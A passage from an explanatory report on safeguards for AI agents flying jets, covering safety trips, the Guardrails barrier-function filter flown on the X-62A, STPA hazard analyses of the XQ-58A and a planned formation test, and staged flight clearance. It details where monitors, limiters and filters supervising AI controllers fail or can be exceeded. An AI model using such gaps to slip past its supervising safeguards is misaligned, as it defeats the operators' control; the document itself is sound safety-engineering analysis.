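Monitors can also conflict. One may require a turn away from a boundary while another requires a straight pull away from a hill. Skoog describes a NASA system for small drones that runs several monitors and gives priority to the one guarding against the worst consequence. If an uncrewed drone hits another aircraft, it can kill someone, while hitting the ground may damage only property, so avoiding the aircraft comes first. The X-62A mostly avoids this problem because its trips all lead to the same response.

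### Early trips and late trips

Skoog's slides set out two requirements for collision avoidance, "Avoid Collisions" and "Do Not Impede the Pilot". A threshold that acts earlier makes it easier to avoid collisions but harder not to impede the pilot. The right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In a test, an unnecessary trip usually means a delay of a few minutes while the crew sets up the run again. In combat, it could take control from a pilot during an evasive turn, and pilots may switch off a system that does this often. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment. The X-62A's trips can act earlier, although Singletary and colleagues argue that cautious trips can keep an aircraft from doing demanding work near its limits.

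Engineers need more than a recording of the moment of the trip to tell a nuisance trip from a late one. The table below shows three imaginary trips at 6.8 g on a jet with a 9 g structural limit. In each, the load factor keeps rising at the same rate for 0.15 seconds after the trip. The last column gives the peak load factor when engineers replay the manoeuvre in a simulator with the trip switched off.

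| Rate of rise at the trip | Peak after the trip | Peak without the trip | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g per second | 6.9 g | 7.0 g | Nuisance trip |
| 5 g per second | 7.6 g | 9.4 g | Worked as intended |
| 12 g per second | 8.6 g | 11.0 g | Late trip |

Moving the fixed threshold can't correct both faults. Raising it to 7.1 g would remove the nuisance trip, but the fastest pull would then peak at 8.9 g. A better rule also considers how fast the load factor is changing, such as tripping when the load factor predicted 0.15 seconds ahead reaches 7.5 g. The gentle manoeuvre then causes no trip, and the fastest pull causes one at 5.7 g and peaks at 7.5 g. But rates calculated from noisy sensor readings are even noisier, which can cause new false alarms.

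Sensor noise is recognisable because one reading jumps past its limit while the readings before and after it, and those from duplicate sensors, stay normal. If this happens once in 1,000 readings and the monitor takes 50 readings a second, it causes a false trip every 20 seconds on average. Requiring three bad readings in a row would make such trips extremely rare, as long as the errors are independent of each other. But it would delay each genuine trip by 0.04 seconds, which adds about half a g to the peak of the fastest pull in the table.

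False trips also add up across limits. If each of 200 limits caused one false trip every 1,000 flight hours, the crew would have one every five hours on average.

Teams can look for both faults before they depend on the safeguard. In 2015, the Have Raider project flew the aircraft that is now the X-62A with an automatic air-collision avoidance system that only recorded when it would have acted, as Hobbs and colleagues recount. The safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other jet. This method can reveal nuisance activations at little risk, but the aircraft never flies the recovery, so the team cannot directly measure whether the system would have acted in time. For their own test, Hobbs and colleagues planned separate runs in which a scripted controller, rather than the neural network, would fly the aircraft towards the limits. A script can repeat the same approach at a slightly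 higher speed each time, so the team can measure how the remaining margin shrinks.

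## Safety filters that correct unsafe commands

A safety filter corrects an unsafe command so that the agent can keep flying. This is useful when a team wants to see how an agent flies along the edge of its airspace for a minute, because a safeguard that ends the run at the first mistake would leave them with only a few seconds of data. Singletary and colleagues built a filter called Guardrails for this reason. In one of their tests, a pilot rolled towards a forbidden area for about 25 seconds without entering it or ending the run.

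Unlike a safety trip, a filter has to predict how the aircraft will respond to a command. If the prediction is wrong, the correction may be too small or too late, but the safety trips that Hobbs and colleagues planned to keep outside their filter could still act.

### Safe sets and lost causes

Engineers describe safety with a function h(x), where x is the aircraft's state, including its position, attitude and load factor. The function is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For an altitude floor, the simplest choice is

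h(x) = H − H_min

where H is the altitude and H_min the floor. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set. This set is forward invariant under a given controller if an aircraft that starts inside it always stays inside it.

No controller can make this particular set forward invariant. For example, a jet with a 4 g cap could be 250 metres above the floor, in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second. The pull-out formula used earlier for altitude floors gives a height loss of about 285 metres before the jet levels off, even if it reaches 4 g at once. The jet starts above the floor and within its load limit, but it will go through the floor whatever the controller does.

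A better function subtracts the height that the recovery needs:

h(x) = H − H_min − R(1 − cos γ)

R is the radius of the pull-out and γ is the dive angle. For the diving jet, h is now about −35 metres, so the jet counts as unsafe even though it is still above the floor. In this simple model, if a controller starts the 4 g pull before h falls below zero, the jet levels off at or above the floor.

Some run-time assurance systems predict the aircraft's path under the untrusted controller and switch to the backup only when that path would break a limit. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples in which, because of inertia and delay, the backup takes over too late to keep the aircraft within its limits. The Simplex architecture avoids this by requiring the switch to happen while the backup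 can still recover, but this can take control away from the untrusted controller in situations that would have turned out safe.

### The smallest change to a command

An optimisation filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the agent wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here u is the command that goes to the aircraft, ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a positive constant. The inequality, called the barrier condition, allows h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, but does not allow it to fall at the edge, where h is zero. If there is always an available command that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function.

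A load-factor limit of 4 g makes a simple example. Let h = 4 − N, and suppose the load factor N follows the delay model from the first section, dN/dt = (u − N)/τ. The barrier condition then becomes

u ≤ N + ατ(4 − N)

The table shows the highest command that the filter would let through.

| ατ | At 1 g | At 3 g | At 4 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 g | 3.5 g | 4 g |
| 1 | 4 g | 4 g | 4 g |
| 2 | 7 g | 5 g | 4 g |

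With ατ = 1, the filter is identical to a command limiter set at 4 g. A smaller value makes the load factor build up more gently, which is easier on the crew. A larger value lets the agent briefly command 7 g to reach 4 g sooner. In the model, the load factor never exceeds 4 g with any of the three settings, but the larger value would be the riskiest on a real jet that overshoots its commands.

This example is easy because a suitable command always exists. With an altitude floor and a badly chosen h, the barrier condition might require 6 g from a jet that may pull only 4 g. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that an arbitrary h may fail the condition, especially when the commands have limits. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls checking this "notoriously challenging". A designer could clip the command to 4 g or relax the condition,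 but according to *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, either step loses the formal guarantee.

The choice of h also affects which controls the filter uses. The same paper describes a version of h built from position and velocity. With it, the filter could steer a simulated aircraft away from another one but could fail at a geofence, because it never used roll, which an aircraft needs in order to turn. The team solved this by building h in stages that follow how roll angle affects turn rate and turn rate affects position.

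Some researchers train a neural network to represent h, so the safeguard itself may contain learned errors. Checking such a network everywhere quickly becomes impractical, since ten points along each of eight state variables make 100 million combinations. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) avoid this problem by checking the learned function only in the region that the system could reach in the next short interval. Their monitor raises a warning if the function is invalid there. They tested it on a satellite rendezvous task, so its value for a fast-moving aircraft is still unknown.

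### Testing an escape route in flight

Guardrails finds its safe set by simulation. Its designers supply a backup controller and a small set of states in which the aircraft is plainly safe, such as having finished a turn away from a boundary. From the aircraft's current state, the software simulates the backup over the next T seconds. The state counts as safe if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in the small set. The margin is

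h_I(x) = min(lowest h along the simulated path, h_b at the end of the path)

where h_b is positive inside the small set. For a jet 400 metres above the floor in the same 30-degree dive, the simulated pull-out bottoms out 115 metres above the floor, so the first term is 115 metres. The method resembles that of Auto GCAS, which also predicts an escape path, but Guardrails uses the margin to adjust commands gradually.

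When several limits apply, the software uses the smallest margin. The margins have to be on comparable scales, so for the geofence the team converted distance into a measure of time to collision.

The X-62A's backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. The turn took the jet away from the fence, and holding altitude kept it between the floor and ceiling. The team tuned the manoeuvre in simulations and adjusted it after pilots described how it felt.

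An optimisation filter could use the same simulated path, but it would also have to calculate how a small change in the current state shifts the whole path. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) points out that this means solving 72 differential equations at every step for an aircraft model with eight state variables. Flight computers may not be fast enough to do this. Guardrails avoids most of these calculations by blending two commands.

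### Blending the pilot with the backup

The blended filter is a weighted average:

k = (1 − λ)k_desired + λk_backup

λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

Here h is the margin from the simulated escape. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot or agent has almost full control. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how early the backup's share begins to grow.

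Suppose an agent near the altitude floor commands 0 g, which would make the jet drop, and the backup commands a 2 g pull-up. The filter's command is then 2λ:

| βh | λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 g |
| 0 | 1 | 2 g |

If β is 1 per 500 feet, these rows correspond to margins of 1,500, 500 and 0 feet. The filtered command reaches 1 g, enough to hold the jet level, at a margin of about 350 feet. The jet sinks when it is above that height, and the filter pushes it up when it is below. An agent that keeps commanding 0 g would therefore stay around 350 feet above the floor without reaching it. If the agent commanded −1 g instead, that height would drop to about 200 feet.

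The blend is safe because the backup alone flies the aircraft at the edge of the safe set, which contains only states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. The blended command also stays within the permitted range because it is an average of two permitted commands. Both properties hold for any positive β, so designers can choose its value for comfort and performance.

However, blending does not make the smallest possible correction. In the first row of the table, the filter changes the command while the aircraft still has 1,500 feet to spare. An optimisation filter would not change the command until the barrier condition required it.

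### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues had already used the method on a quadrotor, which stopped from more than 100 kilometres an hour without crossing a vertical geofence. In September 2024 they tested it at Edwards Air Force Base with the Air Force Test Pilot School, completing 14 test points over five flights. The pilot's job was to try to break the limits. In their paper, released in March 2026, they describe this as, to their knowledge, the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

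The load-factor test described earlier used only a command limiter, with limits of 0.2 and 4 g, so it provides no evidence that the blended filter works.

The altitude test used a band of 18,700 to 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling and then tried to dive through the floor, but the jet stayed inside the band throughout. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot steered away from a limit, λ fell quickly towards zero. This matters because a filter that resisted motion in both directions could stop a pilot from escaping the limit.

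In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and the jet banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then commanded a hard roll towards the fence, but λ stayed close to 1 and the jet hardly rolled.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot flew at the fence with the nose about five degrees down, so that the jet would reach the fence and the floor at about the same time. The filter banked the jet to about 60 degrees while commanding 1 to 3 g to keep it off the floor. The pilot ended the run by taking over after about 140 seconds. In another test, the jet banked to 75 degrees to stay inside the fence. The pilot flew away, turned back for a second attempt and reached the floor. The pilot then pulled hard, which the software allowed, but it limited the command to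 4 g. In the longest of these tests, the pilot tried to break the limits several times over ten minutes.

The 75-degree bank left little margin under the 4 g cap, because a level turn at that angle needs about 3.9 g. If the jet had started to sink, it could have climbed only by reducing its bank, which would have widened its turn towards the fence. A team that sets limits for a filter has to check that the backup can satisfy all of them at once.

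Fourteen successes are also a small sample. Even if the test points had been independent trials, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But the team chose the tests and repeated similar manoeuvres, so the flights can't be used to estimate how often the filter would fail in general use.

### Overshoots, bouncing and early corrections

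The paper reports a "100% success rate" even though the load factor overshot its limit by fractions of a g, as described earlier. The commands stayed within bounds each time, so "success" may refer to the commands rather than to the aircraft's response.

The altitude test had a different flaw, a mild up-and-down oscillation as the pilot kept pushing against a limit. The earlier example of an agent commanding 0 g suggests why. The filter pushes the jet up when it is below the balance height, and the jet sinks when it is above, so the filter acts like a spring. With β at 1 per 500 feet, a small disturbance would make the jet rise and fall about once every 25 seconds. In this simple model the filter does very little to damp that motion, and any delay in the aircraft's response makes the oscillation worse.

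The team could have reduced the oscillation with a blending function that took control away more sharply, or with a stronger backup manoeuvre. They did neither because they wanted the pilot to keep adequate authority near the limits. An uncrewed aircraft flown by an AI agent has no pilot whose authority needs protecting, so its designers might reasonably use either option.

Van Wijk and colleagues, who include two members of the Guardrails team, have since proposed a different remedy. Their filter still averages the desired and backup commands, but at each moment it calculates the smallest λ that meets the barrier condition along the simulated escape path. They first compared it with exponential blending on a moving point that must not cross a line. The desired controller pushed the point towards the line at full power, and the backup braked at full power. The point oscillated at the line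 under exponential blending but came to rest there under the new method.

The team next simulated an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second towards a geofence. With exponential blending, λ jumped between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rocked from side to side, although it stayed inside the fence. With the new method, it flew smoothly along the boundary. The new method solves 24 differential equations per step, compared with 72 for the optimisation filter and 8 for exponential blending. Unlike a full optimisation filter, it mixes roll and load factor in the same proportion, so if only the roll command is dangerous, it changes the load factor as well. The team has so far published only simulations of the method.

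Exponential blending also helps explain why Guardrails intervened so early near the altitude floor, since λ shrinks gradually with distance and never reaches zero. A larger β would shorten the zone in which the pilot feels the filter but make the correction inside it more abrupt. The rapid loss of speed in some tests is more serious, because the filter did not control airspeed at all.

### What the guarantee assumes

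The proof behind Guardrails applies to a simplified model. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass with no angle of attack or sideslip, and assumes that load factor and roll rate follow their commands with a simple delay. It also leaves out wind and the equation for airspeed, the latter because the filter did not control airspeed.

Such a model cannot represent a stall, which weakens the guarantee when the jet is slow. The jet described in the first section can just support its own weight at 120 knots. At 200 knots it can produce at most about 2.8 g, enough for a level turn at 69 degrees of bank but not at 75. If the simulated backup includes a 75-degree level turn, the real jet will stall or sink instead, and the filter will have approved a state the jet cannot escape. The angle-of-attack limit that the team suggests adding would help prevent the stall, but the simulated backup would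 also have to account for the lower lift available at low speed.

The backup's guarantee holds only if the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank, when the filter needs to act. Agents in a dogfight are often inverted, and the guarantee does not cover them then. The manoeuvre also needs room. At 250 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, a 180-degree turn carries the jet about 7.4 kilometres sideways, so in a narrower block of airspace, a turn away from one fence would cross another.

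The filter also depends on accurate sensors. If the altitude reading is 200 feet too high, the filter will let the aircraft descend 200 feet below the intended floor, and its calculations won't reveal the error. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to cover errors in the estimated state. Designers can also add a margin, as they would for a trip. Neither approach helps much if a sensor fails and its error is larger than the designers allowed for.

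Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the model. They reply that engineers routinely design flight controls with simplified models, and that filters built on even cruder ones have kept drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots safe. They argue that the same theory gives practical assurances for the full aircraft.

Theory supports using a safety filter based on a simple model of the aircraft, under certain conditions. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* proves that an aircraft following a safe velocity command stays within the safe set if it starts far enough inside and its tracking error decays faster than the filter lets it approach the boundary. For example, if the filter lets the margin shrink by 10 per cent a second, the error measure used in the proof must shrink faster than that. A test team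 could measure this in flight. Singletary and colleagues cite similar results but give no such figure for the X-62A, and the load-factor overshoots show that the jet did not follow its commands exactly as the model predicted. Their flights are good evidence that the simple model was adequate at the speeds and attitudes they flew, but do not prove that it is adequate in the rest of the flight envelope.

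A newer simulation gives modest further support for simplified design. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) describes a filter designed for a single flight condition, Mach 0.7 at 25,000 feet, and tested on a fuller model of the aircraft's movement and rotation in all three dimensions. The filter kept roll rate, sideslip and sideways load within their limits using only two controls, and its calculations required two clipping operations and some fixed arithmetic. A simpler filter that protected only roll rate and sideslip let the sideways load exceed its limit. However, the manoeuvre was very gentle, with a peak roll rate of about 2 degrees a second, compared with the 300 an F-16 can reach.

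### A human pilot, not an agent

The introduction to the Guardrails paper describes the filter as supervising both human pilots and AI flight controllers, but a human pilot supplied the commands in every flight test the paper reports. The filter uses the same formula in both cases, and a pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test. Still, there are reasons to expect an AI controller to behave differently from a human pilot.

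The blended filter limits where the aircraft goes, but not how roughly it flies. A pilot who wants to cross a boundary usually holds the stick in one direction, but an agent may reverse its commands many times a second, as the section on simulation described. When λ is 0.37, the filter passes on 63 per cent of each swing, so if an agent alternates between 0 and 4 g, the aircraft would still receive a command that jumps by 2.5 g.

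The proof also requires that the desired command not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. A single neural network normally meets this condition, though its output may still change very steeply. An agent that switches between several specialised networks, as Lockheed Martin's did in the AlphaDogfight Trials, may not meet it. A team could smooth the switch, or show separately that the filter tolerates the jumps.

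*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* reports the nearest published test of a barrier filter with an agent on this aircraft, which was done in simulation. The learned controller introduced in the first section held a simulated X-62A, modelled on flight-test data, on course towards another aircraft, and an optimisation filter designed on a much simpler model steered it clear. The simulator would have stopped the run if the aircraft had broken limits on angle of attack, load factor, control-surface movement and other quantities, but the filter did not enforce those limits. The team tuned the filter's settings by hand until the avoidance manoeuvre stayed within them. This shows that the aircraft could avoid that collision within the monitored limits, but doesn't guarantee that it could do so in another encounter.

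The safety-rule tests of April 2026, part of a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS, came closer to filling the gap left by the human-flown tests because they involved an AI agent. But Kohler does not identify the method behind the rules or report how many times they corrected the agent, so this account can't yet fill that gap.

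## Finding the hazards the safeguards miss

Limiters, trips and filters guard against hazards their designers thought of. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method of looking for hazards the designers missed. One team applied it to the XQ-58A before agents first flew that aircraft, and another applied it to a proposed formation-flight test that might use the X-62A.

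STPA starts from the idea that a system can cause an accident even when none of its parts has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Listing the parts that might break, with a failure rate for each, would probably not have revealed the problem.

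### From losses to requirements

An STPA team first lists losses, the outcomes that nobody involved will accept, such as a death, a destroyed aircraft or a flight that yields no data. It then identifies hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses. One hazard might be flying too close to another aircraft, and the matching constraint would be to keep a minimum distance.

Next, the team draws a control structure, a diagram of which people or software give each command and what information comes back. Each of these controllers acts on some picture of the situation, and missing or misleading feedback can make that picture wrong.

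The team then asks when each command in the diagram would create a hazard. The method groups these cases, called unsafe control actions, into four kinds. The table gives an example of each for a remote pilot's command to pull up.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command when it is needed | The jet dives towards its altitude floor and the pilot does not pull up |
| Giving the command when it is dangerous | The pilot pulls up into an aircraft flying just above |
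| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The pilot pulls up when there is too little height left to recover |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The pilot keeps pulling until the jet slows down and stalls |

Finally, the team works out why a controller might take each unsafe action and writes requirements to prevent it. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that abandons a landing when it has too little fuel for another attempt. Its software estimates the crosswind at the runway from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude, and aborts at once if the estimate is too high. The remote operator has heard from the ground that the crosswind is acceptable and expects the aircraft to land. When it aborts without warning, the operator asks it to try again, and it aborts again.

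The software and the operator have each responded reasonably to the information available to them. The remedies are to send the software the crosswind measured on the ground, warn the operator before an abort, and give low fuel priority over a crosswind estimate.

### An agent that could do anything

Engineers traditionally analyze hazards by dividing a system into parts, estimating how often each part fails and combining the results. This works for valves and wiring, which fail at measurable rates. Leveson and Thomas argue that it doesn't work for software or people, because their errors aren't random in the same way. A network with frozen weights gives essentially the same output whenever it receives the same input, so a bad command results from its training and the situation, not from wear.

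STPA doesn't need a failure rate or an explanation of how the network reaches its decisions. For the XQ-58A, Bowers and Thomas treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards could handle that. The question was manageable because the agent could only command load factor, roll rate and throttle, request control, and disable itself.

This approach doesn't take into account how well an agent was trained. It also can't identify what in the training caused a dangerous command, so most of the remedies it produces are changes to the equipment and people around the agent.

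### The XQ-58A's three layers

On 25 July 2023, AFRL flew an XQ-58A under the control of machine-learning agents for the first time, in a three-hour flight from Eglin in Florida. Bowers, of the 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, of MIT, led an STPA of the test beforehand. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents, so neither had designed the whole system.

The test team had three layers of protection:

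- **The aircraft:** its computer clipped the agent's commands and disabled the agent if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits.
- **The autonomy software:** developers had trained the agents in simulation to stay within limits, and an agent would disable itself if it exceeded one.
- **The test procedures:** the team briefed its members on unsafe behaviour to expect, and the remote pilot had to disable the agent by hand if the aircraft exceeded any limit.

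The self-disabling function duplicates the aircraft's own trips, but it isn't fully independent of the agent. A fault that freezes the autonomy software, for example, could stop the agent from responding and from disabling itself.

The control structure also included four people. The remote pilot could fly the aircraft and switch its autonomy mode on or off, while an autonomy operator managed the agent's tasks. A test conductor coordinated everyone by voice, and a chase pilot watched from a crewed aircraft nearby. When an agent gave up control, an automatic manoeuvre levelled the aircraft and held its speed before the remote pilot took over.

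### What the analysis found

The team found new risks when it applied STPA after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, according to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*.

One was that the command limiters capped each command separately, as described earlier, so they could let through a hard pull combined with a fast roll. They also kept no record of earlier commands, so an agent could make larger and larger corrections in alternating directions.

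The second-order response model from the section on setting limits shows how such an oscillation can take an aircraft beyond its limits even when a limiter is working. Suppose the limiter allows commands from 0 to 4 g and a poorly damped aircraft has a damping ratio of 0.3. If the command swings smoothly between 0 and 4 g at the aircraft's natural frequency, the load factor swings between about −1.3 and 5.3 g. The aircraft goes well beyond both limits, although the limiter passes every command. Bowers and Thomas describe the automatic trips as acting on speed and altitude, so the trips might not have stopped the oscillation either. They recommended adding a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres, not just excessive commands.

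The team also could not easily change the speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft disabled the agent. To test this cutoff, they would have had to fly to the real limits. If the limits were adjustable, a team could raise a 5,000-foot floor to 15,000 feet for one flight and check that the agent disconnects there, 10,000 feet above the real floor. The fixed settings also made it hard to enforce the smaller envelope that the team had clearance to fly. MIT AeroAstro reports that the aircraft therefore needed a new envelope-protection mechanism.

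The most serious finding was that the remote pilot's display could show that autonomy mode was on when no agent was flying. An agent had to request control and the aircraft's computer had to consent, so the mode could presumably be on while that exchange was incomplete. If an agent gave up control without the pilot realising, the pilot might wait for it to correct a problem. In the 30-degree dive used in earlier examples, the aircraft loses about 125 metres for each second the pilot waits. Bowers and Thomas call such scenarios "potentially catastrophic" in their abstract, and they recommended an unambiguous display of the agent's status.

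According to the abstract, the automatic handover manoeuvre also created risks. One plausible example is an agent disconnecting while it is turning away from the chase aircraft. The manoeuvre levels the wings, which stops the turn and could leave the two aircraft on a collision course.

AFRL announced in *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft* (ASDNews, 2023) that the flight had "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". A single flight is weak evidence for that, because it tests a safeguard only if the agent does something the safeguard should stop. A dangerous combination of commands is still dangerous even if the agent didn't happen to use it. Bowers and Thomas's verdict that the framework was "effective but imperfect" is better supported.

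### Have Leash, an analysis before the design

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA earlier, before anyone had built the system. Many of the requirements in earlier sections come from their hypothetical test, Have Leash, in which a neural network flies an X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed leader. A filter corrects commands that would cause a collision or cross a geofence. An envelope monitor and a safety pilot provide further protection.

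The network's commands go through the filter to a control selector, which passes either those commands or the pilot's to the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues examined the signals between these components. The table lists some of the unsafe actions they identified.

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network sends no command | A fault in the network | Send a default command and alert the pilot |
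| The filter sends an unsafe command | The selector expects a speed in knots and receives feet per second | Use the units and format that the selector expects |
| The filter corrects a command too late | Its calculation takes too long | Finish within part of the time available |
| The filter sends no safe command | The crew turned it off, then on again after crossing the geofence | Check the aircraft's position and warn the crew before they turn it on |
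| The monitor does not hand control to the pilot | A fault in the monitor | Switch to the pilot by default |

Some of these hazards are ordinary engineering errors. If a command of 500 feet per second were read as 500 knots, the requested speed would be almost 70 per cent too high. A mistake like this could cause the loss of the aircraft even after months of work to improve the network.

The filter and the monitor can also interfere with each other. When the monitor trips, it disconnects both the network and the filter, because their commands reach the aircraft by the same route. If the filter is turning the jet away from a geofence at the last safe moment and the turn exceeds one of the monitor's limits, the monitor will disconnect the filter mid-turn. The jet could then keep flying towards the fence until the pilot takes over.

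The requirement that the filter work within the monitor's limits would prevent such a conflict. Hobbs and colleagues don't say how hard it would be to build those limits into the filter, which would then have to satisfy more limits at once.

The team also anticipated confusion over who is in control. If the monitor hands the aircraft to the pilot but reports that it hasn't, the pilot may not know to start flying. If it reports a handover that hasn't happened, the pilot could interrupt a safe test. The team proposed requiring the monitor to report its status correctly, but this doesn't explain how anyone would notice a wrong report. The selector can also report its state to the crew, which offers a possible check.

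Starting early let the team change the design on paper. The analysis showed that the crew needed more feedback, including reports of the network's status and faults. It also raised the question of what happens when the crew changes the geofence during a flight. The team decided that the safety pilot should be flying during any change, and that the crew's interface should check whether the aircraft has enough room to avoid the new boundary.

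One unconvincing requirement is that the filter should keep using the network's last command if the network's signal disappears. If that command was to roll at 90 degrees a second, the jet would be upside down two seconds later. The filter would still act to prevent a collision or a geofence crossing, but neither task requires the jet to stay upright. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early-stage research, and a design team would need to test them in simulation before relying on them.

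### Time, judgement and missing probabilities

The XQ-58A analysis took 11 days across three sessions, two of which included training. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with the test team, operators and system specialists attending in person.

In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner applied STPA to a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320, fitted with six electric propellers, and identified 73 unsafe actions from 33 commands. They needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials to become comfortable with the method, and found that it took significantly longer than a traditional test hazard analysis. Leveson and Thomas report the opposite, that STPA requires far fewer resources than traditional methods. The findings may differ because Leveson and Thomas compare STPA with techniques such as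 fault trees, which can take far more work than a flight-test team's usual hazard worksheets.

The team spent some of the time learning how the aircraft worked. Team members insisted that its flaps did not move during a roll, although according to the documentation they did. The engineer who had programmed the controller then explained that the command was in the code but had been disabled. The team also found a display that showed whether the automatic flight controller was healthy but not whether it was in control, a problem much like the one on the XQ-58A. They knew of the XQ-58A analysis, so they may have been looking for this, but finding it on such a different aircraft suggests that the problem isn't unusual.

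STPA normally assigns no probabilities. McCafferty and Bumgardner found this useful because nobody could dismiss an unsafe action by saying an operator would never do it, so they had to consider when an operator might. But a team with 73 unsafe actions and a limited budget has to decide which to address first. STPA can connect each action to a loss, such as a death or missing data, but it doesn't estimate how often that loss will occur.

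In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe a project in which specialists from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard assessments, and found flaws that the earlier teams had missed. Thomas and Van Houdt warn that success is limited without trained people and an experienced facilitator. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook and the XQ-58A analysis, so these sources are not independent endorsements of the method.

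A team has no simple way to know when it has found every important scenario. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This should help, but reviewers can only check for interactions that appear in the control structure. If the team leaves the chase aircraft out of the control structure, even a well-organised set of scenarios won't show that the handover manoeuvre could cause a collision with it.

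STPA doesn't replace engineering tests either. McCafferty and Bumgardner's analysis identified limited aircraft performance as a hazard and prompted a discussion of battery capacity, but it couldn't establish whether the team had chosen the right batteries. An STPA of an agent can likewise show that a test needs a limit on combined pull and roll, but engineers still have to calculate the limit and test the software that enforces it.

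Bowers and Thomas conclude that teams should use STPA during design. The XQ-58A's design was already fixed when they analysed it, so some problems needed what they call "band-aids". They considered changes to test procedures effective but often heavy-handed. For example, a team could prevent a dangerous combination of pull and roll by lowering the caps on both, but the agent then couldn't pull hard even when it wasn't rolling. McCafferty and Bumgardner had the same difficulty with their model aircraft, whose configuration was largely settled. Most of their remedies were therefore checklists, training and briefings, which work only if people follow them.

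## Clearing the agent for flight in stages

Once a test team at Edwards has listed the hazards, the agent still needs a clearance before it may fly. A clearance is a commander's written permission to fly a specific set of tests under specific conditions. It covers much less than certification, which would allow an aircraft type into ordinary service. Teams usually work up to the riskiest flights in stages, each exposing the agent to something the previous stage did not.

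| Stage | What it adds | What the team should show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent's decisions over whole flights | Few or no violations, and a known worst margin for each limit |
| Hardware in the loop | The real flight computer and its connections | Commands arrive on time and in the right units, and the safeguards disconnect the agent |
| Flight against simulated opponents | Real air, loads and sensors | The jet responds as predicted, and the safety pilot can recover after a disengagement |
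| Flight near a real aircraft | The risk of collision | The jets keep their distance in slow-closing set-ups before fast ones |
| Flight in a modified fleet aircraft | A standard jet with new equipment | The jet flies normally under a human pilot, and control passes cleanly to and from the agent |

### What ground tests catch

The second stage can reveal problems that thousands of simulated flights miss. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained by reinforcement learning to point a small satellite's sensor while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, ten with the software on the satellite's type of processor, and eight that added a control board and reaction wheels, which turn the satellite. In the processor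 tests, the team found an error in how the software calculated its commands, and also found that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them.

In these tests, the processor sent commands to a simulator, which sent back the satellite's new position. Engineers have often tested flight software with recorded inputs instead. Such tests can confirm that the code runs, but the recording does not change when the software makes a mistake, so engineers can't see how one bad command leads to the next.

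Timing matters more on a fighter. An agent that acts 50 times a second has 0.02 seconds to compute each command. If the flight computer takes 0.04 seconds, each correction arrives 0.02 seconds late. The load factor rose at 12 g per second in the fastest pull in the earlier table of safety trips, and at that rate the delay adds about a quarter of a g.

The X-62A's design removes some of the risk at this stage because agents send commands to the jet "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model", says Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, in a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Developers who train agents through the same interface are less likely to find out during a flight that they have mixed up units.

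### Who gives permission

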